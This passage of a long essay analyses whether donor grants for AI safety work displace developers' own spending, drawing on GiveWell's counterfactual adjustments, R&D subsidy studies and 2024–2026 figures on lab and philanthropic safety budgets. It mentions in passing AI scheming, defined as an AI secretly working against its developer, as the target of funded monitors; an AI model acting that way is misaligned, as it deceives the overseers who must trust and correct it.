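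A donor can also wait to see whether the developer starts building the tool. Suppose that *p* is 0.5, *r* is 0.95 and the tool would be useful for three years. Funding it today is worth 5.0 units per dollar. If the donor waits three months and the developer starts building, the donor can spend the money elsewhere for 1 unit per dollar. If the developer doesn't start, the donor funds the tool, which has lost a twelfth of its value to the delay and is now worth 9.17 units per dollar. The average is 5.08, so waiting is slightly better. But if the developer's version would deliver only 60% of the value, funding today is worth 6.75 and waiting is clearly worse.

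Asking a developer to match the grant gives an answer that is hard to interpret, because a developer that would have built the whole tool anyway will gladly pay half. Suppose the donor thinks half of developers would have built it anyway, and that a fifth of the others would also accept the offer. Acceptance then raises *p* from 50% to 83%. The donor has less money at stake, but much of it may only cover half of what the developer would have spent anyway. In this example, a refusal is the best sign that the developer wouldn't have paid for the tool itself.

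A recoverable grant may work better when the donor can't wait. In April 2025, after the US government froze its aid, GiveWell's *Short-Term SMC Campaign Gaps* (2025) recommended about $3.2 million to cover only the preparations for malaria drug campaigns in six countries. Grantees had to return unused money if US funding resumed during the preparations. GiveWell mostly funded the organisations that the US government had been paying, so that the government could more easily take over again. US funding resumed in time for the campaigns in every country except Cameroon. A safety donor could pay in monthly instalments and stop if a developer releases an equivalent tool.

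### Whether the guesses are good enough

In 2024 a reader asked GiveWell why it had chosen a probability of 20% for Sokoto instead of 1% or 80%, and a staff member, Chandler Brotak, replied that such estimates are necessarily subjective. In Burkina Faso, GiveWell's 25th-to-75th-percentile range for the adjustment was 23% to 64%, which put the programme's value at 11 to 24 times that of cash transfers.

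The value of displaced money is also uncertain. In 2017 GiveWell estimated that the government spending its charities influenced was about 75% as valuable as cash transfers. In a later spreadsheet, it valued government money for malaria and similar programmes at 0.0051 units per dollar, against 0.0034 for cash, or about 150% as much. That is double the 2017 estimate, though the earlier figure covered a broader set of programmes. None of the probabilities in the table above had a source that an outsider could check.

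A donor who uses the neglectedness score instead of making these guesses is in effect guessing that *p* is zero. An uncertain estimate of 50% is better in a field where firms are known to pay for similar work.

The donor may not need a precise figure for *p* either. Suppose its other grants do 5 units of good per dollar. With *v* = 10, *r* = 0.6 and *u* = −0.5, the jailbreak tool does more good per dollar than those grants if *p* is below about 77%. If the developer's version would be nearly as good, with *r* at 0.95, the threshold falls to 50%. The donor only has to judge whether *p* is above or below the threshold, and can fund a different project if it can't tell.

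Long-run effects are harder to include. GiveWell did not model the possibility of a government adopting a programme years after a charity shows that it works. Funders can also come to rely on one another. With the $276 million grant, GiveWell will supply roughly two thirds of the money for bednet campaigns in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, up from 36% in the previous round. One of its main uncertainties is whether other funders will cut their commitments in this round or later ones. Similarly, a developer that gets free testing tools for three years may stop hiring people who can build them.

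Better evidence is possible. In 2024 GiveWell paid the Center for Global Development, a think tank, to study why other funders leave open the gaps that GiveWell fills (GiveWell, *Center for Global Development*, 2024). GiveWell also publishes "lookbacks", which compare the results of past grants with its predictions (GiveWell, *Podcast Episode 29*). A lookback on a funded project can't show what would have happened without the money, so a safety donor would learn more about *p* by recording a probability for every proposal and later checking what happened to the ones it rejected.

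### Funders who wait for each other

Everyone the donor asks whether a firm would pay has something to gain from the answer. An applicant wants the donor to believe that no firm would, and a developer that has already budgeted for the tool would still prefer to get it for free.

In 2014, GiveWell's *Donor coordination and the “giver’s dilemma”* described the same problem between philanthropists. Alice and Bob are each willing to fill a charity's whole funding gap. If either learns that the other plans to give, they can support something else instead. Neither has a reason to be honest about their plans, and each does better by waiting for the other to decide. EA Forum's *Philanthropic coordination* describes how this can leave the best charity with nothing. Two donors prefer the same charity, but each gives to a different second choice, assuming the other will fund the favourite.

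Even a modest chance of donor funding can lead a developer to wait. Suppose the tool costs $1 million and is worth $1.5 million to the developer now, or $1.2 million if it arrives a year late. If the developer builds it now, it gains $0.5 million. If it waits and a donor pays, it gains $1.2 million. If it waits and no donor pays, it builds the tool a year late and gains $0.2 million. Waiting is the better choice if the developer thinks the chance that a donor will pay is above 30%.

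*p* is close to 1, because the developer will build the tool as soon as it gives up on the donor. But a donor who surveys the field during that year will find nobody building it and may conclude that *p* is low. The donor therefore needs to ask what the developer would do after a firm refusal, as well as what it is doing now. GiveWell may have had something similar in mind when it added 20 points because other funders take its grantee's plans into account. Funders that leave a gap for a charity might fill it if the charity weren't there.

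Paying for the work also teaches developers to wait next time, an effect that the estimate for a single grant leaves out. Donors can reduce this effect by announcing in advance what they will not fund, or by offering only part of the money. When Open Philanthropy was planning its early grants, GiveWell wrote that concern about other donors' incentives would often mean not filling a whole gap. In conversation notes published by Open Philanthropy (2016), the economist S. Nageeb Ali called this "splitting" a defensible solution. The large funder moves first, small donors can see how much remains for them to give, and nobody has to negotiate with each donor separately.

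Hoffman, in *GiveWell and the problem of partial funding*, objects that splitting treats other donors as opponents before they have done anything to deserve it. He also argues that a fair share for Good Ventures, the foundation behind Open Philanthropy's grants, should reflect how much richer it is than the other donors. Both objections are weak when the other funder is a developer, because its duty to shareholders gives it a reason to let others pay, and it is often richer than the donor. But splitting only works if the donor is willing to leave the tool unbuilt when the developer refuses to pay its share. If the tool is a test that mainly protects outsiders, the donor may care too much about the result for the developer to believe it would do that.

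### Several funders claiming the same result

Another objection is that several funders can each take full credit for the same result. Suppose a jailbreak tool needs a set of attacks from one donor, software from a second donor, and staff time and model access from a developer. Each part costs $400,000, and the finished tool does good worth $1 million. *Shapley values* (Sempere 2019) defines a participant's counterfactual impact as the value of the world with that participant minus the value without it. The tool would not exist if any one of the three were missing, so each can claim the full $1 million. The claims add up to $3 million, and each participant believes it got $1 million of good for $400,000, even though together they spent $1.2 million on a tool worth $1 million.

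The individual sums are correct if the other two participants have irrevocably committed their money. If they are still undecided, a donor who says yes may draw in $800,000 of other people's money, which calls for the same correction as in the pills example and no new theory of credit. If each of those dollars would otherwise have done a dollar's worth of good, the donor's contribution adds $200,000 of value for $400,000.

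Sempere prefers Shapley values. A participant's Shapley value is the average value they add when they join a project, taken over every order in which the participants could join. In the example, the tool appears only when the last of the three joins. Each participant is last in two of the six possible orders, so each gets a third of the credit, or about $333,000. Since that is less than $400,000, all three can see that the project isn't worth its cost.

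Shapley values always add up to the total, and participants who contribute equally get equal credit, as EA Forum's *Shapley values* explains. Manheim (2023), in *Cooperative or competitive altruism*, calls them the "indisputably correct" way to think about counterfactual value when people cooperate. His reason is that much of what effective altruists achieve depends on others, such as the local partners who distribute bednets.

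Shapley values can mislead a donor when one funder is enough. Suppose the tool costs $1 million and is worth 10 million units, and either the donor or the developer could pay for it alone. Whoever joins first adds all the value, so each has a Shapley value of 5 million units, and the grant looks worth 5 units per dollar. But if the developer would certainly have built an equally good tool at once, *p* and *r* are both 1, and the formula gives −0.5 because the grant adds no tool and releases money that does some harm.

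If Alice and Bob are each sure that the other will pay, each estimates a counterfactual impact of zero, and the charity may get nothing. Shapley values do better here because both are positive, which gives Alice and Bob a reason to contribute. But they could also agree to pay half each, without estimating what every possible group of funders would have achieved. With ten funders, there are 1,023 such groups. Shapley values are more useful after a project ends, when a donor wants to divide the credit among several teams before deciding which to fund again.

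## How much private spending grants have displaced in practice

Critics and supporters of grants for commercially useful safety work disagree first about how much a firm cuts its own spending when someone else pays. Economists have measured this mainly for government subsidies to companies' research and development (R&D), but also for grants to charities. Their estimates range from a firm cutting its own spending by a dollar for every dollar it receives to a firm adding several dollars.

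### Why comparing winners with losers misleads

Suppose an agency gives a firm $0.5 million for research. The next year the firm spends $3 million of its own money on research, while a rejected applicant spends $1 million. The $2 million gap doesn't show that the grant raised private spending, because the agency may have picked the firm for its already strong research programme. If the firm would have spent $3.5 million without the grant, the grant displaced private money dollar for dollar.

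There is a real danger of grants displacing private spending in the US Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) programme, which funds firms with fewer than 500 employees. Wallsten points out in *The R&D Boondoggle* that the programme's rules told officials to choose proposals for their technical merit and commercial potential, as a private investor might. Winners' answers about whether they needed the money are weak evidence, because a firm that hopes for another grant is unlikely to say no.

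Early studies often handled this problem badly. David, Hall and Toole reviewed them in *Is Public R&D a Complement or Substitute for Private R&D?* (1999). They found mixed results and complained that researchers rarely made clear what experiment they were trying to imitate.

### Two studies of the same US programme

Wallsten (2000), in *The Effects of Government-Industry R&D Programs on Private R&D*, studied 513 firms involved in SBIR between 1990 and 1992. He needed something that affected how many awards a firm won but was unrelated to how innovative the firm was, so he used the SBIR budgets of the agencies to which each firm could apply. Agencies have to spend these budgets, which means firms in fields with large budgets win more awards.

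In a simple comparison, each award was associated with about 2% more employees. After the correction, the figure fell to about 1%, which Wallsten could not distinguish from zero.

Wallsten could measure research spending only for listed companies, which have to publish it, so he had 81 observations. Each award was worth about $500,000 and reduced a firm's own research spending by about $530,000. He concluded that the awards displaced private research dollar for dollar, but his estimate is imprecise. Its *t*-statistic of 2.30 implies a 95% confidence interval from about 16 cents to $1.97 of displacement per dollar. In the earlier example of a jailbreak tool that a developer would probably build later, the grant is worth about 9 units per dollar if *p* is 0.16 and 3.5 if *p* is 1.

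The correction also works only if agency budgets are unrelated to firms' research plans. If military contractors were cutting their research after the Cold War for reasons unrelated to the awards, and the Defense Department had an unusually large SBIR budget, the method would wrongly attribute some of those cuts to them.

Howell (2017), in *Financing Innovation*, used a more convincing method to study SBIR grants from the US Department of Energy. The department holds competitions on narrow topics such as solar-powered desalination. The comparison works as follows:

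1. Officials rank the applicants in each competition, usually about ten.
2. A separate office decides how many awards the competition gets, 1.7 on average. The officials don't know this number when they rank the applicants.
3. The second-ranked firm therefore wins in some competitions and loses in others, for reasons unrelated to its quality.
4. Howell compares firms just above the cutoff with firms just below it, allowing for rank. Because the two groups were similar beforehand, a later difference between them is probably an effect of the grant.

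Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. An earlier version of the study, *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (Howell 2014), covers 7,436 firms, with rankings from 1995 onwards. A first-stage grant of $150,000 raised a firm's chance of later getting venture capital from 10% to 19%, and its chance of earning revenue from 52% to 63%. Howell describes the effects as statistically significant. A later report for the department, *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy* (Howell 2019), also found that firms had about 19% more employees than they would have had without the grant.

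Howell concluded that the first-stage grants did not crowd out private capital on average. However, she measured money from outside investors, not what firms spent on research from their own funds, so her result doesn't directly contradict Wallsten's. It also doesn't show that total venture investment rose, since the investors might otherwise have backed other startups. Within the programme, she found that firms that won grants did not appear to harm the applicants that lost.

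Comparing applicants on either side of a cutoff is most informative about those near it. The best applicants might have found private money more easily than those that barely won. This is less of a worry here than usual, because Howell found that the officials' rankings didn't predict which firms would succeed.

Wallsten and Howell also studied different awards. Wallsten looked at larger, later-stage awards, and 61 of his 513 firms had won more than ten in three years. Howell's positive results come from small first-stage grants. In NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, she reports that awards do seem to crowd out private investment when they go to larger firms that win many of them.

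### Israel, defence research and the wider literature

In *Do R&D Subsidies Stimulate or Displace Private R&D?*, Lach (2002) compared Israeli manufacturers with and without government subsidies during the 1990s. Each shekel of subsidy led small firms to spend 11 more shekels of their own. Large firms spent less of their own money, but that effect was not statistically significant. Since most of the subsidy money went to large firms, a shekel of subsidy added 0.23 shekels of private spending on average, which was not significant either. His 2000 working paper had put the average at 0.41.

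These subsidies usually paid half the cost of a project, and the firm had to pay the rest. The working paper's accounting makes it possible to estimate how many of the projects would have happened anyway. Take a project that costs two shekels:

- If the firm would not have done it without the subsidy, it now spends one shekel that it would not have spent, a change of +1.
- If the firm would have done it anyway, it saves one of the two shekels it would have spent, a change of −1.

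Let *q* be the share of subsidy money that goes to projects firms would have done anyway. If their other projects don't change, the average change in private spending per shekel of subsidy is (1 − *q*) − *q*, or 1 − 2*q*. An average of 0.23 implies that *q* is about 38%. For the large firms, whose own spending fell, *q* must be above 50%. A safety donor wants to know something close to *q*, but the estimates behind it are too imprecise to rule out much higher or lower figures.

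The result for small firms is odd by the same calculation, because matching can add at most one shekel for each shekel of subsidy. An effect of 11 would mean that one subsidised project led to many others, for instance by paying for a laboratory or reassuring lenders. Part of the effect may be statistical noise, so a donor shouldn't expect leverage of 11 to 1.

The most positive recent results are for defence. Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2025), in *The intellectual spoils of war?*, used data on industries in OECD countries and on French firms. To avoid the selection problem, they relied on changes in defence research budgets, which governments mostly set for military reasons. When government-financed R&D rose by 10%, private R&D rose by 5% to 6%. The effect in dollars depends on how much each side already spends. If firms spend $2 for every government dollar, each extra government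 dollar brings in $1.00 to $1.20 of private money.

Governments often buy the weapons and equipment that they pay firms to develop, which may explain much of this effect. *Guaranteed Markets and Corporate Scientific Research* (Belenzon and Cioaca, 2021) matched $5.9 trillion of US government contracts to listed companies and found that firms add their own money to research contracts to improve their chances of winning lucrative purchase contracts later. A philanthropist who pays for a safety tool usually can't offer anything similar.

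Other studies find much less. *Additionality or crowding out* (2016), which also used data on French firms, reports either no extra private research or some displacement, with more displacement at medium to high levels of subsidy. Dimos and Pugh, in *The effectiveness of R&D subsidies* (2016), combined 52 studies of firms published since 2000. After adjusting for differences in method and journals' tendency to publish striking results, they rejected the claim that subsidies crowd out private spending on average, but found no evidence that subsidies increase it substantially. Individual estimates vary widely, and Ugur and Trushin note that more than 40% show either crowding out or no effect.

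A finding of "no effect" on a firm's own research spending can be good news for a donor, because it means each dollar of subsidy adds a full dollar to total research. On average, then, the literature doesn't support the claim that grants mostly replace private research budgets.

### Size, shortage of money and stage of work

A firm is financially constrained if it can't raise money for projects it expects to be profitable. This often happens to new firms, because investors can't tell whether an untested technology works and the firm has no collateral to offer lenders. A grant lets such a firm fund projects it otherwise couldn't afford. A firm with plenty of cash has already funded the projects it thinks are worthwhile, so a grant for one of them frees up the firm's own money.

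Howell's results fit this explanation. The effect on venture capital was largest for the youngest firms. It was also larger when venture capital was scarce, and larger in new industries such as solar and wind than in coal and gas. She thinks the grants worked because firms used them to build prototypes they could show investors. The award itself seems to have mattered little as a mark of quality, and nearly all of the roughly 30 venture capitalists she interviewed agreed.

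Company size matters in Britain too. Ugur (2021), in *Information Asymmetry and Risk Aversion*, studied 43,650 firms and found that subsidies increased research on average. The effect was larger than average for firms that were small, young or far from the technological frontier. It was not significant for firms that were larger, older or closest to the frontier, as the leading AI developers are.

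*The causal effects of R&D grants* contrasts Howell's result with a cutoff study by Bronzini and Iachini, which found that grants had no effect on average. Howell describes their sample as 171 large firms in northern Italy that had to share the costs, so the difference may again come from the type of firm.

The stage of the work also matters. SBIR firms that win a first-stage grant can apply for a second of up to $1 million. Howell found that this larger grant had no measurable effect apart from a small increase in patenting. Almost 40% of first-stage winners didn't apply for it, and a disproportionate number of those had already raised venture capital. This suggests that once a prototype exists, private investors fund many of the best projects themselves. Second-stage applicants were therefore a weaker group, so their poor results don't prove that late-stage grants are always useless.

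There is some dispute about firms that win grants repeatedly. Howell found that each earlier award reduced the effect of a new one on patents by about 20%. Cohen (2026), defending the programme, argued that repeat awards reflect accumulated capability, not abuse, and that firms attract over $4 of other Defense Department money for each SBIR dollar. But capable firms are the most likely to find money elsewhere, and the $4 figure doesn't show what they would have received without the award.

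The way an agency invites proposals can change who applies. The US Air Force traditionally ran SBIR competitions on specific topics, such as replacing the silver paint on aircraft. After 2018 it also ran open competitions, where firms could propose anything they thought it would need. Howell and her colleagues found that winning an open award increased venture investment, patenting and military use of the technology, while winning a conventional award had no measurable effect. The open competitions attracted more firms without earlier defence contracts, but open awards also had larger effects than conventional ones among firms that entered both kinds of competition. A safety donor who asks for bids on a tool that every developer already wants may similarly attract established suppliers that would have built it anyway.

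### When the recipient is a charity

Many safety grants go to nonprofits, which can lose other donations as a result. That loss is also hard to measure. Andreoni explains in NBER's *Do Government Grants to Charities Crowd Private Donations Out or In?* that a natural disaster makes both governments and private donors give more to the Red Cross, so both kinds of giving rise even if one partly replaces the other.

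In a 2011 paper, Andreoni and Payne followed more than 8,000 US charities over time and estimated that each extra dollar of government grants reduced private donations by about 75 cents. Their estimate in an earlier draft, which covered about 3,100 charities, was 56 cents, so the result depends a good deal on which charities are in the sample.

The fall happened mostly because the charities did less fundraising, which accounted for between 70% and more than 100% of it, depending on the type of charity. Donors' own reactions to the grants accounted for at most 30% of the fall, and in some cases slightly increased giving. In the neutrality theorem, by contrast, other contributors give less because the grant has already paid for what they wanted.

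*Do Grants to Charities Crowd Out Other Income?* (Andreoni, Payne and Smith, 2013) has a better comparison group and a more encouraging result. It compared British charities that won lottery-funded grants with others that applied and failed. It found no crowding out overall, and small charities benefited most.

A nonprofit that makes safety tools could respond to a grant by putting less effort into finding customers, much as the US charities cut their fundraising. The donor can discourage this through the grant's terms. Andreoni and Payne suggest requiring charities to match part of a grant with new private donations, and a safety donor could ask for new sales instead.

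### Paying somebody else to do the firm's work

Most research on subsidies covers payments to the same firm whose spending is measured. Many safety grants instead pay a nonprofit or university to produce something that a developer might have made for itself. The effect of financial constraints depends on who receives the grant. A young vendor with little cash can do more if it receives the grant, but may have to cut its own research if the grant instead pays another organization to build a free rival tool.

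The available evidence on publicly funded research outside firms mostly concerns work that firms build on. *Effects of Government R&D on Private R&D Investment and Productivity* estimated from US economic data that a dollar of government contract research in industry led firms to spend about 27 cents more of their own money. It found only weak evidence that research in universities and government laboratories also increased private spending. Dyevre (2024) found that knowledge from publicly funded research made firms more innovative and productive. Public research patents were more than twice as likely as private ones to draw on scientific publications. A new method for understanding what happens inside AI models could similarly encourage developers to do more work of their own, whereas a finished jailbreak tool is more likely to replace something they would have made.

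The closest evidence on replacement comes from cuts in US federal funding. Babina, Howell and colleagues followed researchers on grants at 22 universities and found that private companies replaced part of the lost funding. Researchers who lost federal money published less and were about half as likely to found a high-tech startup, but twice as likely to be named inventors on a patent. The companies had more reason than the government to keep control of the results. So in the earlier formula, *p* was well above zero but *r*, the share of the value that the private version delivers, was below 1. The study doesn't estimate how much of the lost money companies replaced.

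### Money that moves inside a company

Even the best of these studies can miss the displacement that critics of safety grants worry about most. Researchers usually observe a firm's total research spending, not its spending on each task. Lach discusses how a firm might use a subsidy for a project it would have done anyway and spend the money it saves on another research project, in which case its total research spending may not fall.

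In the earlier example of a developer with a fixed budget of 100, a study of its total research spending would find no displacement, although 90% of the grant had in effect gone to capabilities. The average result in Dimos and Pugh's review is consistent with this outcome.

Wallsten's result looks less worrying by the same reasoning, because a developer that cut its total research budget would not be moving the money into capabilities research.

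Developers might also compete with the grantee for staff. Lach notes that when scientists are scarce, a subsidised project can force a firm to drop another project. If a donor pays a nonprofit to hire three of the few people who can test frontier models well, a developer that wanted to hire them may do less testing, even if it never hears about the grant. Spending figures may not show the drop in testing, because the developer can spend the same money on other staff.

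### Developers and young vendors

No study covers companies quite like the largest AI developers, which have tens of billions of dollars in revenue. The large Israeli manufacturers and the British firms near the frontier are better comparisons than energy startups. For cash paid to a large developer to do work it already wants, the evidence supports a starting guess for *p* of more than one half. The guess should be lower if the developer has no plans for the task or would gain little from it.

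The guess is less reliable for a grant to an outside nonprofit. A $1 million project is small next to a large developer's budget, and the people who set that budget may not know about it. If a developer's safety team has its staffing fixed for the year, it may use a tool the project produces and carry on with its other work, though the grant is more likely to displace the developer's spending over several years.

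Howell's results are a better guide for young vendors. Only 10% of comparable firms raised venture capital without the grant, which suggests a low *p* for a first prototype. It is above 0.1, because other firms may have continued with their own money or another grant, and about half earned revenue without the award. AI vendors also differ from energy startups, which need more capital and take longer to bring a product to market. Since the grants mattered less when venture capital was plentiful, similar grants would probably do less for AI vendors during an investment boom. They are most likely to help a new firm with an untested method that investors don't yet understand.

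A vendor that already has customers and investors is more like the firms that win many SBIR awards. Donors who help pay for its later rounds could also subsidise deals that would have happened anyway. Howell and her colleagues found that this happened with US state tax credits for startup investors. The credits increased the number of such investments by about 18% but did not appear to create jobs or new high-tech firms, partly because company insiders and founders' relatives claimed them for investments they would have made regardless.

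### Measuring displacement for AI safety

A safety funder could use Howell's method without running an experiment. It would rank all its proposals before deciding how many to fund, keep the scores, and check two years later whether any firm had done the work described in the proposals that narrowly missed funding. These near misses are more informative than other rejected proposals because they are closer in quality to the funded ones. GiveWell did a small version of this when it followed up on unfunded bednet distributions, but without a ranking.

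Even a small sample would help. If firms did equivalent work for half of 24 near misses, the 95% confidence interval for *p* would run from roughly 30% to 70%. In the earlier example, the jailbreak tool was better than the donor's other grants as long as *p* was below about 77%, so these 24 cases would be enough to justify funding similar tools. Narrowing the interval to 40–60% would take about 96 cases, so several funders might have to pool their records.

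To learn whether grants change what firms do, the funder would also need to follow proposals that narrowly won. It would need about 90 proposals on each side of the cutoff to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall from 50% to 30% in the share of tasks that firms pay for. Wallsten favours the economist Adam Jaffe's idea of awarding a small part of the grants at random. A safety funder could do this with little loss by holding a lottery among proposals that it finds equally good.

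Testing whether free tools displace private spending requires a different method. A donor could give a new testing tool to half of a few hundred companies that deploy AI, make the others wait six months, and compare how much staff time each group spends on testing. There are too few frontier developers to run this comparison with them, but the donor could give a developer early access if it agrees to report its staff hours for each safety task before and after it gets the tool. Those figures would show whether the developer had moved people from jailbreak testing to other safety work or to capabilities, which its total research budget would not show.

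## Which AI safety work firms pay for

Critics and supporters of grants for commercially useful safety work also disagree about which tasks firms would pay for. Few people doubt that developers will pay to train models to follow instructions. It is less clear whether they will pay for research into how models work internally, or for tests of whether a model could help someone build a weapon. A donor needs to know how *p*, the chance that a firm would fund the work without a grant, varies by task.

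### What developers published up to 2024

Delaney, Guest and Williams (*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, 2024) collected 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024 on preventing large-scale accidents and misuse. They sorted the papers into nine approaches, then added two that researchers elsewhere were pursuing but that none of the 80 papers fell under. For each approach, they asked whether the work would help a developer's reputation, satisfy regulators or make its products more useful.

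| Approach | Papers | Developers' incentive |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 31 | Strong: makes models more helpful and less offensive |
| Mechanistic interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) | 19 | Indirect: helps with hiring and may lead to better models |
| Robustness to unusual or hostile inputs | 10 | Strong: lets customers use models where mistakes are costly |
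| Safety evaluations | 9 | Fairly strong: regulators increasingly ask for them |
| Studying and reducing power-seeking | 3 | Weak so far, and some methods could make agents less useful |
| Honest AI | 3 | Strong: fewer false answers |
| Safety by design (alternatives to today's training methods) | 2 | Weak: far from current products |
| Unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge from a model) | 2 | Moderate: similar methods help with privacy law |
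| Model organisms (small models built to misbehave, for study) | 1 | Weak: risks bad publicity and legal liability |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | Mixed: agents must cooperate, but blame for accidents is unclear |
| Controlling untrusted AIs | 0 | Mixed: could allow wider use of risky models |

The top four approaches account for 69 of the 80 papers. Delaney and colleagues thought model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design might progress slowly without outside funding, because they had few or no papers and developers' incentives to work on them seemed unlikely to improve much. One disincentive is that a court may be more likely to find a developer negligent if the developer's own research had already demonstrated the danger.

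Developers can have a strong incentive to work on a problem even if they publish few papers on it. They would gain a lot from models that make fewer false statements, and Delaney and colleagues expected them to do more work on honesty, though perhaps without publishing it.

Incentives also vary within an approach. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give the kind of answers they prefer. Researchers first developed this as a safety technique, but it also makes chatbots much more helpful. The same approach includes debate, in which two AI systems criticise each other's arguments and a person decides which is right. Debate might one day help people supervise AI on questions they can't answer themselves, but it was too undeveloped to use in products, so developers had much less reason to pay for it. A donor who saw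 only the approach's total of 31 papers could wrongly conclude that debate was well funded.

### What counting papers leaves out

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers a larger and broader sample of 1,178 safety and reliability papers from January 2020 to March 2025, by five companies (the same three plus Meta and Microsoft) and six US universities. The sample also includes research on what happens after a product is released. Corporate work increasingly concentrated on alignment and testing before release. Only 4% of the companies' papers on generative AI dealt with high-risk areas of use such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. Six corporate papers were about behavioural risks such as flattery and persuasion, and none covered addiction or emotional attachment to chatbots.

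Strauss and colleagues attribute this partly to commercial incentives, since a company that documents harm from its own product may attract lawsuits. The profit motive can't be the whole explanation, because universities don't sell chatbots and still devoted only 6% of their papers to the same areas. Universities probably publish little in these areas partly because they lack the companies' data on how people use the products.

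Neither study measures spending. A paper may take one researcher a month or a large team a year, and some of the work developers care about most never becomes a paper. Strauss and colleagues found only four papers on moderation and filtering, although companies use both widely. Delaney and colleagues warn that developers may keep robustness research secret so that attackers can't learn from it. A donor who treats a lack of papers on jailbreak filters as evidence of neglect may therefore fund work that developers are already paying for.

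The published record is also becoming less complete. Strauss and colleagues found that publication declined somewhat between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind, possibly in part because of competition. The searches missed published work too. Delaney and colleagues found some papers by searching titles for particular words, so they missed DeepMind's Melting Pot, a set of tests of how AI agents cooperate. Their count of zero for multi-agent safety is therefore too low, as they acknowledge. Strauss and colleagues seem to have had an incomplete record of an OpenAI paper on following instructions, which has about 13,000 citations.

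### What developers spend now

More direct evidence appeared in September 2026, when Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that developers report how they divide their computing power. In a sample week in July, about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research went to safety, according to The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI*. The share was about 12% for research that AI systems carried out themselves. (One news report, Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, describes these shares as safety monitoring, but other coverage refers to safety work in general.)

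Anthropic classed work as capabilities work if it helped safety and capabilities equally, so the 6% leaves out some of the commercially useful safety work that donors are most likely to displace. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, Anthropic also pointed out that safety research usually needs less computing power than training a frontier model. Safety's share of staff time could therefore be much higher.

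Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, including the cost of serving customers, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks from AI* (2026). If half of that went to research, and 6% of that half to safety, Anthropic spent about $270 million on computing for safety in six months, not counting researchers' pay. If only a quarter went to research, the figure is about $134 million. Either amount would be large next to most donors' budgets, but these estimates are rough, and the 6% comes from one week in July that may not be typical.

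The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* reports that Anthropic's draft prospectus for a public share sale didn't disclose how much the company spends on safety research. In the draft, Anthropic described the returns on safety investments as unclear and warned that safety research competes with model development for computing power, money and skilled researchers.

Money may now be the least scarce of the three. thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* puts Anthropic's cash at $131 billion after its latest fundraising. In the earlier model, a grant that saves money for a developer with easy access to capital doesn't speed up its capabilities work. A grant that saves skilled researchers' time could still speed up that work if the developer moves them to capabilities.

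thezvi also thinks that the public prospectus plays down Anthropic's willingness to bear real costs for safety. A prospectus is addressed to investors, so it is weak evidence of what the company will actually do. It does suggest that a donor shouldn't expect developers to pay for expensive work just because they say they care about safety.

Developers and their suppliers also fund outside research. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists several examples:

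- Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business are among the backers of the Alignment Project, a pooled fund of over £27 million at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body.
- Google DeepMind joined several other funders in offering up to $10 million for research on multi-agent safety.
- The chip maker Nvidia committed computing power that it values at $250 million over five years to research in Britain on the safety and security of AI agents.

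Multi-agent work is one of the three areas where Delaney and colleagues expected a gap to last. The $10 million from several funders shows how quickly such a gap can start to close, though it is still a small amount.

Developers can also stop funding grants. The Frontier Model Forum, the large developers' industry body, announced awards of over $5 million to 11 projects in *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. One award went to Apollo Research for monitors that look for signs of scheming, in which an AI secretly works against its developer. Manifund reports that the AI Safety Fund has announced no grantees in 2026 and seems to be winding down.

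### What donors spend now

Donors' spending has grown even faster than the earlier figures suggested. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and an expected total of over $1 billion in 2026. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, more than in all of 2025. The increase lowers the neglectedness score from about 4.9 to 4, even if nobody else gives anything.

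The donor figures in Manifund's bulletin add up to about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. Some of this money is counted twice, because donors also give through one another, and many of the 2026 figures are targets. The total includes $250 million that Manifund expects from the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. The foundation had not published a list of its AI resilience grants by November 2026. Its money could arguably be counted as a firm's rather than a donor's, because its wealth depends on OpenAI's success.

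Much of the new money goes to work that firms have little reason to fund. Coefficient Giving approved $160 million, its largest AI safety grant so far, for Resolution, a new organisation for rigorous alignment research. Geoffrey Irving, one of the researchers who proposed debate in 2018, leads Resolution. Coefficient Giving also approved $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman establish an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety.

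Another $1 million donated to research like this is now more likely to displace funding from Coefficient Giving than from a developer. This may reduce the donor's impact only slightly, because money released to another safety donor has a high *u*.

Projects may still struggle to find another funder. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a post about jobs at Coefficient Giving, says that dozens of philanthropists hope to give away tens of billions of dollars in the next several years, but that too few people can find and assess projects. Because the post is meant to recruit staff, it may overstate the shortage. If the post is right, a donor who assesses an obscure project may add more value than the field's total funding would suggest.

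Companies that sell safety tools can increasingly raise money from philanthropists as well as ordinary investors. Manifund reports that Coefficient Giving expects to invest hundreds of millions of dollars in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies before the end of 2027. By default, Coefficient Giving gives its shares to the Against Malaria Foundation to avoid a financial interest in companies affected by the AI policies it supports. Halcyon Futures, which starts and funds new safety organisations, makes venture investments of up to $5 million, and sometimes more.

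Some vendors also have ordinary customers. Strauss and colleagues mention LangSmith, Langfuse and Weights & Biases, whose tools help companies record and check what AI systems do once deployed. A company may buy such a tool to catch wrong answers or find out why a product has stopped working.

### How incidents and laws change demand

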